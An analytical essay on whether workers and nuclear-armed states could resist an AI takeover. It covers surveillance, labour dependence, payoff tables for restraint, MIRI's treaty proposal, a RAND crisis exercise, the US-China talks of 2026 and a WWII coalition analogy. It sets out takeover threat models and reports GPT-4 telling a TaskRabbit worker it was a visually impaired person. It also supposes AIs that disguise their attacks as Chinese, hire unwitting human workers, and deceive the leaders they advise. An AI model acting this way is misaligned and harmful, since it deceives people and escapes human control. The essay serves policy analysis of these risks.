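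Beraja and colleagues used the weather again to test whether the technology worked. Weather that normally encourages unrest produced less of it in prefectures where the security agencies had already built up more AI. Facial-recognition systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so it is less likely that these prefectures were calmer simply because they were richer or more modern. The data can't show whether people had become less angry or just more cautious. Beraja and colleagues also do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

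Security agencies that bought more surveillance technology later hired fewer police and put a larger share of the new hires in desk jobs. This may matter more for the prospects of revolt than the cameras themselves, because it leaves fewer officers who could change sides, and those at desks are less likely to face relatives in a crowd. The technology also spreads to other countries, since companies that won these contracts after unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting.

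Censorship targets an earlier stage of protest. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could remove any. Posts that bitterly criticised the state or its leaders were no more likely to be removed than other posts. King and colleagues concluded that the censors were mainly trying to stop collective action, and removed posts that might lead to it even when those posts did not oppose the government.

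When police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, posts about him surged and censorship rose sharply (Harvard Magazine, *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*). King attributed the increase in censorship to the potential for protest. *Dilemma of Criticism* also presents a rival explanation, that the party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The arrest of a famous dissident could both threaten the party's legitimacy and bring people onto the streets, so his case alone isn't enough to choose between the two explanations.

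If King and colleagues are right, the censors understood the assurance problem quite well. A citizen could learn that many others were unhappy, but not that they planned to meet on Saturday. Human censors have to concentrate on public posts. AI could also read private messages at little cost and remove the few that would help people coordinate.

Technology has also helped protesters. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which social media supported protest movements, and AI can do the same. During Kenya's protests of June 2024, a software developer released Finance Bill GPT, a chatbot that explained how the government's proposed taxes would affect ordinary people. The president withdrew the bill that month. The chatbot probably made little difference, since hundreds of thousands of people were already discussing the bill online, but it quickly and cheaply did work for which a movement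 would once have needed lawyers and printers.

An AI-run government would have better access to such tools than protesters would. Protesters could use a chatbot that runs on a company's servers only while the company and the government allowed it. They could run smaller models on their own computers, but the government would have the larger ones, as well as the cameras and the telephone network.

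### How long would AI need people?

Even a government with perfect surveillance would have to care about a strike if it needed the strikers' work. Collier interviewed Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee about how long governments will need people's work. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without any people within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

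Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but these are not very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their brains, which should improve as AI does. Lee thinks the bodies are also a long way behind, particularly the hands, because picking up an object without crushing it requires good touch sensors and precise control of force. He also doubts that robots will soon be cheap and durable enough. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory.

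Suppose companies make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double production every year after that. The table shows how many years they would need to reach a working population of a given size.

| Working robots | If robots never wear out | If each lasts only a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 years | 14 years |
| 10 million | 10 years | 17 years |
| 100 million | 14 years | 20 years |

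Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so her ten-year timeline is possible if fast growth starts at once and the robots are durable. Lee mentions 100 million or a billion, which would take longer even with perfect robots. Ten or more doublings in a row are a lot to expect from an industry that depends on mines, motors and batteries. However, specialised machines could do much of the work, and Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI would design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, instead of using robots.

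Chip factories raise a separate difficulty. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. His reason is that so much depends on unwritten knowledge, such as which setting prevents a fault in one particular machine. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge, since chips are scarce and automating their production would be very profitable. She also expects future systems to learn well enough by trial and error to recover what nobody wrote down.

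Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, though nobody has counted them properly. Thirty million would be about 0.4 per cent of the world's population. So most people already could not directly stop AI by refusing to work, although the miners and engineers who could do so depend on everyone else for food, housing and schools.

Automation might increase the remaining workers' leverage before destroying it. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of most physical jobs and people to do the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to a robot that can't walk. If production stops without that last 1 per cent, a hundredth as many strikers can stop the same factory. Small groups also find it easier to act together. But if a machine can then carry the box, the workers lose that leverage, perhaps within months.

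The effect of a strike would also depend on the industry. A strike in chip factories would stop AI from growing, but the chips already in data centres could run for years. A strike in power stations would take effect within hours or days, but it would also cut off homes and hospitals unless the engineers could disconnect the data centres alone. Some large data centres have their own gas generators, so the strikers would also need the people who supply the gas to join them.

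### An AI that simply pays people

People might not use this leverage at all, because an AI could simply pay them for tasks, as Turchin accepted in the LessWrong exchange. Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme form of this, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks such a society could exist a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra wonders whether an AI could then get by with a few thousand people. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions because the work is so scattered, and getting copper from a mine in Chile, for example, requires somebody at that mine.

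Buying obedience costs far less when a ruler needs fewer people. Paying 30 million people $50,000 a year would cost $1.5 trillion, while paying 10,000 people $1 million each would cost $10 billion, which many large companies could afford. Cotra points out that a small number of willing defectors or people acting under threat could then be enough to support an AI takeover.

AI agents have already begun to hire people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets them pay people for errands that require a body, such as collecting a parcel. In its first weeks, far more people signed up than there were tasks. That spring Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, put one in charge of a shop in San Francisco, and the agent recruited the human staff.

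These are small experiments, and people set up both of them. They show only that some people will accept an AI as an employer when the work is harmless. But work for a hostile AI might look just as harmless to the person doing it. Someone paid to deliver a machine part or reconnect a cable would not know what the job was for. She might not know that her employer was an AI. In a 2023 test of GPT-4, a worker on TaskRabbit asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and the model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight.

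Earpieces would also make skilled workers easier to replace. A strike by power engineers is effective today because few other people know how to run a power station. An AI that has that knowledge and can talk an untrained person through the work needs only somebody who can follow instructions, and people who have lost their jobs to automation may need the money badly enough to accept. The engineers could therefore lose their leverage years before AI can do without human workers.

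Whether strangers took those jobs would depend partly on what else they had to live on. A public income that didn't depend on the AI would make it easier to refuse the work, as strike funds have long done for union members. An AI would also need bank accounts to pay its workers, and a government could freeze them if it still controlled the banks and wanted to.

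## Could nuclear-armed states turn against AI they depend on?

A government that still controlled its banks could freeze an AI's accounts, and one that still controlled its air force could attack it. It is harder to predict whether a government would want to. By the time ministers recognised a takeover, the AI behind it might be routing their country's food deliveries and guiding its missiles, in which case they would be deciding whether to attack a system the country relied on every day.

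### What opting out would cost

People who doubt that states would resist argue that a country would fall behind others if it stopped developing AI while they continued. If it switched off the AI it already uses, it would also lose whatever that AI was doing.

How far a country would fall behind by opting out of AI depends on how much faster AI makes its users grow. Suppose two economies start out equal, and the one that has opted out grows by 3 per cent a year. If the other grows by 10 per cent, it will be almost twice as large after ten years, which is a serious disadvantage for the first country, but allies could make up the difference. If the other doubles every year, it will be more than 700 times as large, and no alliance could make up for that. People who think AI is very dangerous often expect something like the faster growth, so on their own assumptions, a country would find it hardest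 to opt out alone when doing so mattered most.

The more a country depends on AI, the more it would lose by switching it off. If a takeover would take everything the country produces, and switching off would permanently take the share of output that relies on AI, then switching off makes sense only when the chance of a takeover is greater than that share. A country that would lose 5 per cent of its output should switch off once the chance of a takeover passes 5 per cent, while one that would lose 60 per cent should wait until it passes 60 per cent. These thresholds are too high if ministers also care about their citizens' lives, or if people could relearn the lost work within a few years. Even so, ministers would need more evidence with each new use of AI. Switching off an army's AI would be harder still, because a country at war can't spend a few years retraining pilots.

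However, a country could opt out of some AI without giving up all of it. Its government could ban training stronger systems but keep using the present ones, or keep AI out of the power grid and nuclear command but allow it elsewhere. The objection on LessWrong that a country would have to give up AI to oppose it is strong against a total shutdown but much weaker against these measures.

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how governments might fail to manage even that. He tells several versions of a story in which companies adopt software that advises their managers and soon replaces them. Companies that refuse fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry, and the automated companies start trading mostly with each other. They sell people many goods very cheaply, which makes it hard to convince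 a court that they have harmed anyone. Even their directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up farmland, water and air that people need and machines don't.

In one version, governments try harder to keep control and demand detailed reports from automated companies and their banks. But some countries relax their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries either loosen their own rules or fall behind. When worried citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so no shutdown takes place.

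Critch changes who does what from one version to the next, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person soon rejoins them, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member alone. He thinks that shutting down one company or fixing one AI system would likewise not be enough, and that somebody would have to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

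Christiano, who had described his own scenario of gradual takeover two years earlier, argued in the comments that this pressure is too weak. His example was someone who saves 95 per cent of her income in a world where the average is 99 per cent. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold, though simple compounding suggests only a third. If looking after people costs a few per cent of income, a country could afford it almost indefinitely.

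That is a good answer to the claim that competition forces everyone to neglect human welfare. But it doesn't help a country that has to do without AI, since that country would miss the growth altogether. Christiano also made an exception for cases where it is hard to make an AI do what its owner wants, which would include a takeover by misaligned AI.

### Nuclear war or climate change?

Carl Shulman, another researcher who works on the long-term effects of AI, made the main argument in the same thread for expecting states to act. He wrote that the leading powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and that they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain with each other and rich enough to give up a lot for safety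 and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He expected them to treat the threat more like nuclear war than climate change, because their own deaths would be imminent.

Leaders have a more immediate motive to avoid nuclear war than to limit carbon emissions. A president who starts a nuclear war may be dead within the hour, whereas approving a coal-fired power station brings cheap electricity now, and most of the harm falls later and on other countries. Another commenter thought it unrealistic that governments would keep deploying AI through a series of worsening accidents. He compared this to an alternative history in which the Americans and Soviets used nuclear weapons in every war where doing so offered a temporary advantage.

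The nuclear record is less reassuring than it looks, though, because the governments that avoided nuclear war showed very little restraint in building the weapons. They had built about 70,000 warheads between them by the mid-1980s. With AI, the danger may lie in building it and coming to rely on it, and a government that behaved as it did in the Cold War would do both.

Which comparison is better depends most on whether leaders would hear the truth. Shulman assumed that their AI advisers would be aligned well enough not to lie about a coming extermination. He thought stories like Critch's required an extreme failure of alignment, and that fairly reliable advisers would remove most of the danger. But if the advisers are themselves misaligned, leaders who depend on them may be among the last to find out. So much depends on whether governments can still check what they are told without relying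 on the same AI, for example by giving human analysts access to the raw records.

The number of parties that can build dangerous AI also matters. Shulman's argument relies on there being few, and he accepted that the situation could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. The speed of the economic penalty matters too, since a government can tolerate falling behind by a few per cent a year for much longer than being overtaken within months. Governments did phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it helped that industry soon had affordable substitutes.

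The last of these facts is whether leaders could take back decisions they had handed to AI. One commenter imagined governments that let AI run their armed forces because it had done well at everything else. In this scenario, the systems are honest but less competent than everyone thinks, and they persuade their leaders to make hair-trigger threats that set off a war. Shulman doubted that an AI trusted with nuclear weapons would predict the result so badly. The commenter answered that leaders might misjudge its competence, and that once fighting had begun they might leave it in charge even if they could override it, because events were moving too fast for people. This seems the most plausible way for a government to become unable to turn against its AI even though it kept every legal power to do so.

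Shulman conceded that the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, even with aligned AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out.

### When would a state hold back?

A simple game makes the disagreement more precise. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI or continue with it. The table shows what one state gets for each combination of choices.

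| | The other restrains | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state continues** | 3 | 1 |

If the state thinks the other will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to it on average, and continuing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is better if p is above one half. This is therefore an assurance problem, and two states that trusted each other enough would both restrain themselves.

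Now suppose that continuing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner of the race would dominate the world.

| | The other restrains | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state continues** | 5 | 1 |

Continuing is now worth 1 + 4p, which is always more than the 4p from restraint, so the state continues however much it trusts the other. Both states get 1, although both would have got 4 if they had restrained. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) points out that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races both ways in 1978, so which table fits rival states is an old question.

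If leaders believe AI is dangerous, the second situation can become the first. Suppose a takeover would lower each state's payoff by 20 on the same scale, and each state's leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance of one unless both states show restraint. The expected loss is 2, and subtracting it from both states' payoffs in the three outcomes where at least one state continues gives a new table.

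| | The other restrains | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 4 | −2 |
| **This state continues** | 3 | −1 |

The right-hand column is worse than in the first table, but its two figures still differ by 1, so the decision is the same. The state restrains itself if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

The calculation works for any expected loss k. If the other state restrains itself, restraint is better by 4 − (5 − k), or k − 1. If the other state continues, continuing is better by 1. Restraint is therefore the better choice if p(k − 1) is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 1/k. If leaders think the danger is 20 per cent, k is 4 and they need more than a one-in-four chance that the other side will restrain itself. If they think it is 5 per cent or less, k is at most 1 and they never restrain themselves.

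It therefore isn't enough for one government to be alarmed. Suppose one government thinks the chance of a takeover is 20 per cent, while its rival thinks it is 2 per cent. The rival's expected loss is only 0.4, so it will continue. If the alarmed government knows this, it will continue too, because on these assumptions stopping alone would not make anyone safer. But if stopping alone would cut the chance of a takeover by more than five percentage points, the alarmed government should stop whatever its rival does. That might be true of a country well ahead of everyone else.

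Inspections give each state better grounds for believing that the other is holding back, which raises p. They can also make a state worse off if it cheats, even if it doesn't believe in the danger at all. Suppose two states in the second table have agreed to restrain, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the other state to resume before it has lost anything. A state that cheats gets 1 if it is caught and 5 if it isn't, an average of 5 − 4q. A state that keeps the agreement gets 4, which is better if q is above one quarter.

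So inspectors could miss most violations and still keep the peace, provided they caught the rest in time. Dasdan similarly argues that states that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation without observing each other perfectly, if they are patient and can punish cheating. But with AI, one successful round of cheating might decide everything, leaving the other state no later round in which to punish it. Dasdan also rates AI as harder to coordinate on than climate change or nuclear weapons, though he describes the index behind this ranking as heuristic, and another author could easily have scored the cases differently.

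### A worked design for an agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has drafted a detailed agreement of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at everything until someone can do so safely. That might take decades. The two countries would be the first members of the governing council, and would use their influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in other countries.

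The main rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a system.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed freely |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so training it again would use about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

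Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the limits because training on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep a group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Governments would track new chips as they left the factory and search for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, because the technology for checking them remotely isn't ready.

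The agreement would also ban some research, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could do with 10²² operations in a little over four years what takes 10²⁴ today, and the freely allowed training runs would become as powerful as the prohibited ones are now. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and watch for secret projects. If a country openly refused to comply, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI work by other means.

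This design would be much less disruptive than a shutdown, since hospitals and armies could keep the AI they had. But a ban on training that leaves deployed systems in place would also be limited in what it could do about a takeover that had already begun. If one of those systems were the danger, governments would have to control its use as well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such controls would be more invasive, which is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early. They also concede that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

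They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. They acknowledge that the political will is missing, but argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough. In the payoff tables, however, a state that believes in a 10 per cent danger still continues unless it thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop too. Extinction may well be worse than the loss of 20 used in the tables, in which case leaders would need less confidence in their rival, but they would still need some. Inspections are therefore at least as important to the plan as warnings.

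### Rehearsing a rogue AI crisis

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government, tried to find out what officials might do in a crisis caused by AI. In its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, players took the parts of the senior ministers and advisers who recommend action to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs over two months from spring 2025, each with different players. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players in the fourth run were all officials, while the third run had only one official.

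Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players had to advise the president. The second turn was set a week later, after investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

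In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its deep cooperation at the same time. If terrorists had done it, the players would have wanted a broad coalition that included China.

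Blaming China for a rogue AI's attack would turn the most useful ally into an enemy, while blaming a rogue AI for a Chinese attack would mean sharing information with the attacker. An AI that understood this would have good reason to make its attacks look Chinese. The players looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, and proposed protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

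Once they knew that the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to fight it. They agreed that they would need help from other countries, including China, and wished that a private channel to Beijing already existed. This supports Shulman's view of how governments would behave when the danger was plain. But the players weren't confident of winning. They thought the government had little ability to shut down the affected machines, and many said that an effective response might be nearly impossible after the agents had spread so far. In every run, some players also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against future attacks, so even while fighting an AI, they expected to become more dependent on AI. That could be reasonable if they can trust the new systems, though that is a lot to assume.

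The exercise provides little evidence about a gradual takeover. The AI attacked openly, killed people in the first turn, and had been identified with certainty by the second. Nobody played the Chinese government, whose cooperation the plan required, and the players didn't have to answer to voters for switching off the water supply. Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find gaps in American preparations, and it did that well.

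### What governments had done by December 2026

The United States and China had made promising statements about AI before 2026. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. A year later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement provided for inspections or penalties. In February 2025 the American and British governments refused to sign a much milder declaration at a summit in Paris, although China, France and India signed it.

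Talks became more practical in September 2026. On the 20th Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. They left American restrictions on chip exports out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That probably made it easier to reach some agreement, but one like Scher and colleagues propose would have to deal with chips first.

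Within a week, Donald Trump and Xi had accepted the idea at a summit in Washington. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announce a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The summit produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), but the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

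On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, the public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen and agreed that people must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

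The incident channel is close to what RAND's players had wished for eighteen months earlier. If it works, an American president facing an unexplained cyberattack could at least ask Beijing whether it was suffering one too, although a misaligned AI might be able to interfere with the line. Scher and colleagues' staged version of the agreement also starts with measures like these, to increase transparency and build confidence. But the two leaders agreed to no limits on what either country may build, and neither can inspect the other.

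The larger obstacle is that the two leaders don't seem equally worried. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The US government therefore seems to still expect a payoff of 5 from continuing alone. If Xi also thinks it expects this, he has little reason to hold China back, even if he privately believes the danger is high. But leaders' public remarks are an imperfect guide to their beliefs, and a serious incident could change those beliefs quickly.

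These talks involve only two of the nine nuclear-armed states. Among the others, France is bound by the European Union's AI Act, which goes further than any agreement between the superpowers. The act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks from their most powerful models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. But the act exempts military uses, so it does not keep an army from becoming dependent on AI.

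In the United States, members of Congress have proposed laws that would give the government some of the powers it would need. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal programme to test for dangers such as loss of control. Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to equip the most advanced chips with a way to confirm their location. Its sponsors wanted to stop smuggling to China, but inspectors could use the same technology to check compliance with an agreement with China.

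A testing law would make it easier for a president to stop a dangerous model before the country came to rely on it, because officials would already have the legal authority and some technical staff. It would not reassure the Chinese government unless Chinese experts could see the results. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

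## Does the comparison with the Allies against Nazi Germany hold?

The defenders of resistance on LessWrong expected nuclear powers to oppose an AI-run country as the Allies opposed Nazi Germany. The Allies won even though some of their governments disliked each other intensely, which makes the comparison attractive. But the full coalition formed nearly six years after Hitler's first open military challenge, when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936. Its two strongest members, the Soviet Union and the United States, went to war with Germany only when Germany attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States.

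### How the coalition formed

The treaties after the First World War barred German troops from the Rhineland, in western Germany. Hitler sent them in on 7 March 1936. France had a stronger army, but its foreign minister told the British prime minister that Britain should take the lead, and neither country acted. In March 1938 Germany annexed Austria. Hitler then demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, and at Munich in September Britain and France agreed to let him have it. France had a treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union had promised to help if France did.

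*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) points out that France was in a good position at the time of Munich. Hitler would have needed most of his army to defeat Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions, which would have given France a seven-to-one advantage in the west, where Germany had 517 bunkers. France refused to fight in 1938 but declared war a year later, when Germany had 11,283 bunkers in the west and could spare 35 divisions for that front instead of eight.

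British policy was the main thing that changed in between. After Hitler occupied Prague in March 1939, Britain and France promised to defend Poland. They also negotiated with the Soviet Union, but on 23 August Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler that secretly divided eastern Europe between them. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, Britain and France declared war two days later, and Soviet troops entered Poland from the east on 17 September.

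In the spring of 1940 Germany conquered Denmark, Norway, the Low Countries and France. For most of the next year Britain and its empire fought on with little help from any other army, while the Soviet Union sold Germany oil and grain. The United States sent Britain supplies, and in September 1941 President Roosevelt ordered American warships to fire on German submarines in waters the Americans patrolled, but Congress had not declared war.

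| Country | How it came to be at war with Germany |
|---|---|
| Poland | Germany invaded, 1 September 1939 |
| Britain and France | Declared war, 3 September 1939 |
| Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and Canada | Entered the war in support of Britain, 3–10 September 1939 |
| Denmark, Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg | Germany invaded while they were neutral, April and May 1940 |
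| Greece and Yugoslavia | Germany invaded, April 1941 |
| Soviet Union | Germany invaded, 22 June 1941 |
| United States | Germany declared war, 11 December 1941, four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor |

According to the economic historian Mark Harrison's estimates in *The economics of World War II* (1998), the Soviet Union and the United States accounted for 81 per cent of the Allied great powers' output in 1942. So the countries that chose to fight Hitler were far too weak to defeat him without these two, which were strong enough but had not chosen to fight him.

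This is slightly unfair to Roosevelt, who was already helping Britain in almost every way short of war and might have found a way to enter it. The Soviet Union was also rearming quickly. But nobody can know when either country would have attacked Germany unprovoked, because Hitler invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States first. An AI that had taken over one country and wanted to avoid a coalition could learn from his mistake and leave the strongest neutral powers alone, while still selling them goods, until it no longer had to fear them.

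### Why it took so long

Political scientists call it balancing when states arm or ally to stop another power from dominating them, and buck-passing when a threatened state leaves this to another threatened state. Buck-passing was common in the 1930s. France hoped Britain would bear much of the burden of stopping Germany, Britain hoped to rely mainly on the French army, and Stalin hoped Germany and the western powers would exhaust each other.

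Christensen and Snyder asked why the same countries had behaved so differently in 1914, when they rushed into war to support their allies. They argue that leaders pass the buck when they think defence is easier than attack. A country can afford to wait if its ally could hold out for years, but waiting is too dangerous if a rapid attack could defeat the ally. In 1914 Russian planners feared that France would fall within weeks, so Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready and lost about 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

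In the 1930s people still remembered the trenches of the First World War. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, thought the French defences so strong that Hitler might not even attack them. After the Munich agreement, a senior British diplomat, Alexander Cadogan, acknowledged the warning that a German-dominated central Europe would eventually turn on Britain, but wrote that "many things may happen before that". When France collapsed in 1940, Stalin was astonished and complained, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?"

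This explanation works better for Stalin than for the French, as Christensen and Snyder partly concede. During the Munich crisis General Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that attacking Germany's western defences would be like the Somme, but he told Chamberlain that a joint attack with the British would certainly succeed. He seems to have adjusted his military estimates to suit France's policy of doing nothing without Britain.

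Domestic division made this worse. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 2004 that threatened states often fail to balance because their leaders disagree about the threat, their societies are divided or their governments are too weak to ask for sacrifices. Interwar France had all these problems. When German troops entered the Rhineland, France had a caretaker government and an election a few weeks away, and many French conservatives feared communism at home more than they feared Hitler. Even in August 1941, with most of Europe under German control, the US House of Representatives voted only 203 to 202 to keep conscripts in the army.

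The capitalist and communist governments also distrusted each other. In March 1939 Chamberlain privately admitted to "the most profound distrust of Russia". Poland refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory, which is easy to understand given its later history. That August, Britain and France sent their military negotiators to Moscow on a slow merchant ship. Christensen and Snyder doubt that ideology explains Stalin's choice, because the tsar's government and the French republic formed an alliance before 1914 despite disliking each other almost as much. They may be right about Stalin, but an alliance also needed Polish and British consent, and distrust clearly made both governments less willing to give it.

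The theory gives one reason for hope about AI, because leaders who believed that an AI-run country could overwhelm its neighbours within months would have a strong reason to help those neighbours immediately. But leaders misjudged how quickly an attacker could win before both world wars. In 1914 they expected quick victories and got four years of stalemate. Britain and France then prepared for another stalemate, and Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. No government has any experience of an AI-run country, so each would have to guess how fast it could conquer others, and would be tempted to choose an estimate that allowed it to wait.

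Christensen and Snyder also describe why Chamberlain became bolder after Munich, where he had greatly overestimated the damage German bombers could do. Britain then spent more on fighter aircraft, and by mid-1939 he thought a German air attack would probably fail, which made it easier to promise to defend Poland. By the same reasoning, a country that could run its power stations and hospitals without outside AI would have less to fear from an AI-run country's retaliation, and so would find it easier to oppose that country.

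### How a late coalition won

The Allies could be late and still win because together they were much richer. The table gives the output of the great powers in billions of dollars at 1990 prices, using Soviet figures that Harrison corrected after *Economics of WW2* appeared.

| Year | Allies | Axis | Allied output for each unit of Axis output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1,629 | 686 | 2.4 |
| 1939 | 1,721 | 747 | 2.3 |
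| 1940 | 1,757 | 835 | 2.1 |
| 1941 | 1,798 | 911 | 2.0 |
| 1942 | 1,862 | 903 | 2.1 |
| 1943 | 2,064 | 895 | 2.3 |
| 1944 | 2,325 | 748 | 3.1 |
| 1945 | 2,342 | 466 | 5.0 |

These totals include the United States and the Soviet Union among the Allies from the start, and Japan in the Axis. So for the first few years they measure a coalition that could have formed, which was very different from the one that existed. Early in 1941, Britain faced Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France, whose combined output was about twice Britain's, not counting the British Empire.

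Harrison divides the war into two periods. Until about the end of 1941, surprise, speed and military skill mattered more than wealth, and Germany and Japan came close to winning. When they failed to win quickly, the war became one of attrition, in which the Allies could recover from mistakes and replace their losses. American military spending rose from 2 per cent of national income in 1940 to 31 per cent in 1942 and 42 per cent in 1943. Between 1942 and 1944 the Allies built nearly five times as many tanks as the Axis and more than twice as many combat aircraft.

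However, the Allied advantage was much smaller on the Eastern Front, where most of the German army was fighting. Soviet output was about 70 per cent of Germany's in 1942, after the invasion had wrecked much of the Soviet economy. Poor countries usually collapse under that kind of attack, as Russia did in the First World War. But the Soviet Union devoted about three-fifths of its output to the war and held on until its economy recovered and more American aid arrived. The Allies' wealth decided the war only because Soviet resistance, the English Channel and the Atlantic gave them time to use it.

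Germany and Japan hoped to catch up through conquest. If every territory had kept producing as much as it did in 1938, the Allies' advantage in output within the borders of 1942 would have been only 1.3 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 without China. But output fell wherever the Axis armies went. Germany extracted 30 to 40 per cent of the national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from the poorer countries of the east. An AI-run country might do considerably better, since it could bring its own managers and, eventually, its own workers.

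### The same delay against a faster enemy

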